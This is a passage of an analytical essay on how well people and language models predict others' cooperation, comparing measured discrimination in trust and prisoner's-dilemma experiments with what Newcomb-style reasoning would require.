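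People seem to judge trustworthiness less accurately from a still photograph. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues note in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (2022) that several earlier studies had reported an accuracy of about 55 percent, where guessing gives 50. If accuracy is the same for trustworthy and untrustworthy people, that is a discrimination of 0.10. But many of those studies used the same set of photographs, and some deliberately chose the faces that earlier participants had judged most accurately.

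Jaeger and colleagues photographed 31 people who had played a trust game. In each round, the other player could send them 10 Swiss francs, which the experimenters tripled, and the recipient decided how much to return. A separate group of 131 students looked at the faces and decided whom to trust with real money. In a second study, 266 students were paid for predicting trustworthiness correctly. In both studies, the students' judgements were unrelated to how the people in the photographs had behaved.

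Seeing a face may help mainly because it reveals facts, such as gender, that a label could supply. In another experiment, 422 people recruited online guessed how 94 American students had played the first round of a similar game, in which about three quarters of the students cooperated. Some raters saw a silent video of two or three seconds, some a photograph, some only the player's gender, and some only an identification number. Overall, the raters expected cooperation from 59.8 percent of cooperators and 55.2 percent of defectors, a discrimination of about 0.05. Raters who saw a photograph or video guessed no better than those who saw only the player's gender. When raters learned what both players had done in the first round, all four groups became better at predicting the second.

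| Who made the forecast | What they had to go on | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan's players | 30 minutes of talk in threes | 0.29 |
| Brosig's players | 10 minutes of talk in pairs | At most 0.23 |
| Players in the first study by Sparks and colleagues | 25 minutes of talk in threes or fours | None found |
| Players in their second study | 30 minutes of talk in threes | At most 0.19 |
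| Players in their third study | 10 to 20 minutes of talk in twos or threes | At most 0.33 |
| Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven's observers | A television game show | 0.07 |
| Players in the experiment by Manson and colleagues | 10 minutes of small talk, with no mention of a game | 0.01 |
| Video viewers who had not heard about the game | The same small talk | 0.10 |
| Online raters | A number, a label, a photograph or a short video | 0.05 |

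### How much discrimination a bargain needs

An evidential decision theorist will take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor's discrimination is above just 0.001. Every forecaster in the table seems to exceed that threshold, except the small-talk players guessing about each other's treatment and those in the one study that found nothing. But the threshold is much higher in most exchanges between people.

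Suppose that cooperating costs the agent k, that the partner's cooperation is worth B to the agent, and that the partner cooperates exactly when they expect the agent to. The calculation for Newcomb's boxes then carries over, and cooperating is better when

h − f > k/B.

In Newcomb's problem, k is the $1,000 that the agent leaves behind and B is the $1 million. In Frank, Gilovich and Regan's game, cooperating costs $1 whatever the partner does, and the partner's cooperation is worth $2, so the agent needs a discrimination above 0.5. The games that Brosig, Reed and Manson used have different payoffs but the same ratio. Discrimination was well below 0.5 in every experiment in the table.

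At the 1993 hit rates, a player whose partners acted on their forecasts would earn an average of $1.78 by cooperating and $2.19 by defecting. With the same hit rates and Newcomb's payoffs, one-boxing would earn an average of about $293,000 more than two-boxing.

Many everyday exchanges have an even smaller surplus than these games. If two neighbours can do each other favours that cost the giver $10 in time and trouble and are worth $12 to the recipient, k/B is 0.83. At a discrimination of 0.19, prediction alone makes returning a favour worthwhile only if the favour is worth more than five times what it costs. At the television audience's discrimination of 0.07, it has to be worth more than 14 times what it costs.

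The requirement is higher still if people do not always act on their forecasts. In the small-talk experiment, players' choices matched their guesses about their partner's choice 87 percent of the time. If that rate is the same for players who expect cooperation and players who expect defection, a discrimination of 0.19 in their expectations shrinks to about 0.14 in their choices.

These results are a problem for Gauthier. The payoffs in the 1993 game are three times those used earlier to illustrate his condition. Suppose that 74 percent of a population are conditional cooperators, that they recognise each other and mistake defectors for cooperators as often as Frank's students did, and that each pair's judgements are independent. A conditional cooperator then earns about $1.50 per meeting and a defector about $1.88. So the experiment that best supports Frank's claim that people can detect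 cooperators also suggests that, after half an hour, they can't do it well enough for conditional cooperators to earn more than defectors in a game with these payoffs.

People do better outside the laboratory if they can choose their partners. Frank's cooperators avoided defectors by refusing to deal with them, but the players in these experiments had to play with their assigned partners. Sparks and colleagues suggest that people may use first impressions mainly to decide whom to avoid. They asked players whom they would like to play with again, and the answers weakly supported this idea, but no money depended on those answers.

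Soares's argument is strongest when someone else controls a large benefit and the person receiving it gives up little in return. The driver in the desert is the extreme case, where a discrimination of a few thousandths is enough to make honesty worthwhile for the traveller. The argument may also apply to a job or a long partnership. The measured accuracy is far too low for it to apply to splitting a bill or returning a small favour, where the reasons for decency must mostly be the ordinary ones.

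### What the forecasters were picking up

A good discrimination score does not show that the forecast would have been different if the person had chosen differently, which is what Soares needs. In the game with the 94 students, for example, women cooperated 86 percent of the time in the first round and men 61 percent. A predictor based only on gender could forecast cooperation for every woman and defection for every man. With equal numbers of women and men, it would forecast cooperation for 58 percent of cooperators and 27 percent of defectors. Its discrimination would be about 0.32, higher than that of Frank's students after half an hour of conversation.

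Yet, like the predictor that sorts people by nationality, it would make the same forecast about a particular woman whatever she did. It would also be right only 62 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for forecasting that everyone cooperates.

Conversation can provide better evidence than this, because people may show or state an intention. The contrast between the experiments gives some support to this. Frank's students knew about the game while they talked, so they could form a plan and reveal it through their faces or promises. The small-talk students had no plan to reveal, so they could show only their general character and their feelings towards each other, and their partners' guesses had no predictive value. If knowing about the game explains the difference, observers were mostly reading intentions, which is closer to what Soares has in mind than reading character.

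But the experiments also differ in that the small-talk students had ten minutes instead of thirty and guessed only after choosing their own move. Manson and colleagues also cite two experiments in which people did predict strangers' choices in a game that nobody had announced, though in one of them only generally trusting people could do it.

A forecaster who reads someone's intentions correctly may still be wrong if that person later changes their mind, like the traveller who hears a clever argument in town. Experimenters could test this by recording a conversation, then giving a randomly chosen half of the players a new reason to defect. If observers of the recording made the same forecasts for both halves, the cue did not depend on the final choice. None of the experiments described here did this. Jaeger and colleagues came closest to the reverse, using software to make the same person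 look more or less trustworthy without changing that person's past behaviour.

The small-talk experiment also bears on Lewis's claim that another person in the same position can serve as a rough copy of oneself. The players seem to have reasoned this way, since their guesses about a partner nearly always matched their own choice, but this didn't help them predict what the partner would do. Manson and colleagues suggest that players were either assuming that others were like them or justifying what they had already done. If two players each cooperate 66 percent of the time, independently of each other, they will make the same choice 55 percent of the time by chance. The players were students at the same university, in the same room and facing the same game, but these similarities apparently did little to raise the rate of matching choices above that level.

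Over 90 percent of the small-talk players treated both partners alike, so there was something stable about each person for an observer to detect. For instance, people who grew up in richer neighbourhoods cooperated more. But players looked for the wrong things. After controlling for their own choices, they even expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy, perhaps because such people can be charming.

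Observers can also pay too much attention to the person and too little to the situation. In experiments with American college students and Israeli pilots, people who tried to predict players' choices from their reputations failed to tell cooperators from defectors. Calling the game the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game" affected cooperation much more than the forecasters expected. The players had several rounds, so the result may not apply exactly to a single encounter, but it suggests that knowing somebody for months does not guarantee a better forecast than talking about the game for half an hour.

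### Targets who would rather not be read

Omega's subject can't mislead it, but a player who plans to defect has an incentive to mislead their partner in conversation, because a partner who expects cooperation is more likely to cooperate. Sparks and colleagues included only experiments in which players had this incentive, and they criticise much of the research on first impressions for leaving it out. In many studies, observers judge photographs or films of people who didn't know that a game was coming. In others, the people on film had no reason to care what the observers thought.

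The incentive to deceive was still weak. Students could gain only a dollar or two by lying to someone they might meet again on campus, and few had probably had much practice. A professional cheat who can choose the victim and rehearse the story would probably be harder to predict. The television contestants played for larger sums, and observers were worse at telling them apart than Frank's students were at telling each other apart. This could be because the contestants were better liars or because the observers only watched them and didn't interact with them.

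*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes the long-run problem as an arms race. Frank had argued that natural selection should favour the ability to detect cheats in proportion to the harm they do. By the same reasoning, it should favour the ability to deceive in proportion to what a successful cheat gains. The two abilities might improve at the same rate, but nothing guarantees this. Jaeger and colleagues make a similar point about faces. If any facial feature reliably marked someone as trustworthy, selfish people who had it would benefit, and the feature would stop being reliable.

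So there are theoretical reasons to expect human discrimination to stay well below 1, though not necessarily to fall to zero. The experiments with announced games found roughly this.

### Language models that imitate particular people

A language model can accurately predict how a population will behave but still predict its individual members poorly. For example, it might correctly forecast that 70 percent of people will cooperate without being able to predict which ones.

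Language models have done well at predicting how groups respond on average. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, in which researchers had compared the average answers of people who saw different messages. The model's forecasts of these differences had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, but this doesn't show whether the model could identify which individuals the messages had persuaded.

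Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate individuals with a language model. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the model each transcript, and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, as that person would. The model matched about 69 percent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time. People often report the model's accuracy as 85 percent, which is 69 divided by 81.

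It is sensible to score a predictor that relies on old information against the person's own consistency, since an interview can't be expected to reveal more about a person's answers than their own earlier answers do. A model that knew only the person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71 percent on the same scale, matching roughly 58 percent of the answers. Compared with that model, the interview raised the share of matched answers by about 11 percentage points. The imitations did less well in a set of economic games that included a prisoner's dilemma than on the survey, with a correlation of 0.66 after a similar correction.

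The 81 percent ceiling does not apply to Omega. Omega examines the agent's brain just before the choice, so it does not have to predict how the person will feel in two weeks, as an imitation built from an interview does.

Other researchers call such imitations "digital twins". In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested twins built from each person's answers to about 500 questions. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and their human counterparts' averaged about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's. The extra personal data helped the model rank people, but made little difference to how often it predicted a person's exact answer.

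For a choice between two options, a correlation of 0.2 equals a discrimination of 0.2 if the model forecasts each option as often as people choose it. That would put the twins close to the upper limit for people who have just talked to each other. The comparison is rough, because most of the 164 outcomes were not choices between two options. Both projects used models from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

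Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built the Centaur model by training an existing language model on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data. In nearly every experiment, Centaur gave higher probabilities to these people's choices than psychologists' specialised models for the task did.

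For each forecast, Centaur receives a record of what the person has already done in the same experiment, often over many rounds, so its results don't mean that it can forecast a stranger's single choice. It is more like the onlooker who keeps a tally of a repeated game than the driver in the desert. People who rated the 94 students also predicted better once they knew one earlier move.

In all of these tests, the people being predicted never saw the forecasts and gained nothing by proving them wrong. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a model would predict someone who wanted to fool it, or who could use the same model to look up its prediction.

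### Choosing after a supposed prediction

Philosophers' surveys record what people think they would do in Newcomb's problem, but Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) had people play a version of it, at the end of a session of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 points or nothing. The players read that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier choices, predicted what they would do, and already filled the second box or left it empty accordingly. They also read that 92 percent of earlier players who took only the second box had found the points there, compared with 17 percent of those who took both.

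On these figures, the predictor's discrimination is 0.75, while only 0.08 (20/250) is needed for one-boxing to match two-boxing in expected payoff. One-boxing is worth an expected 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. About 65 percent of the players took one box, a higher share than among professional philosophers.

Shafir and Tversky were studying how people reason about such a predictor, and they did not report testing whether a program could forecast the choices. Their experiment shows that most people will give up a guaranteed gain when they believe that a good predictor has already predicted their choice. It can't show whether this would have made them richer, and it doesn't show that the one-boxers reasoned as evidential decision theorists do. Some may have thought that they could still influence the program, and others may simply have copied earlier players who had done well.

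With stakes like these, an experimenter could use a real predictor. Frank's students would have been accurate enough, since their discrimination was 0.29 and only 0.08 is required. A language model that had seen a player's earlier choices might be accurate enough too. So might a predictor that used only gender, provided that the players didn't know how it worked.
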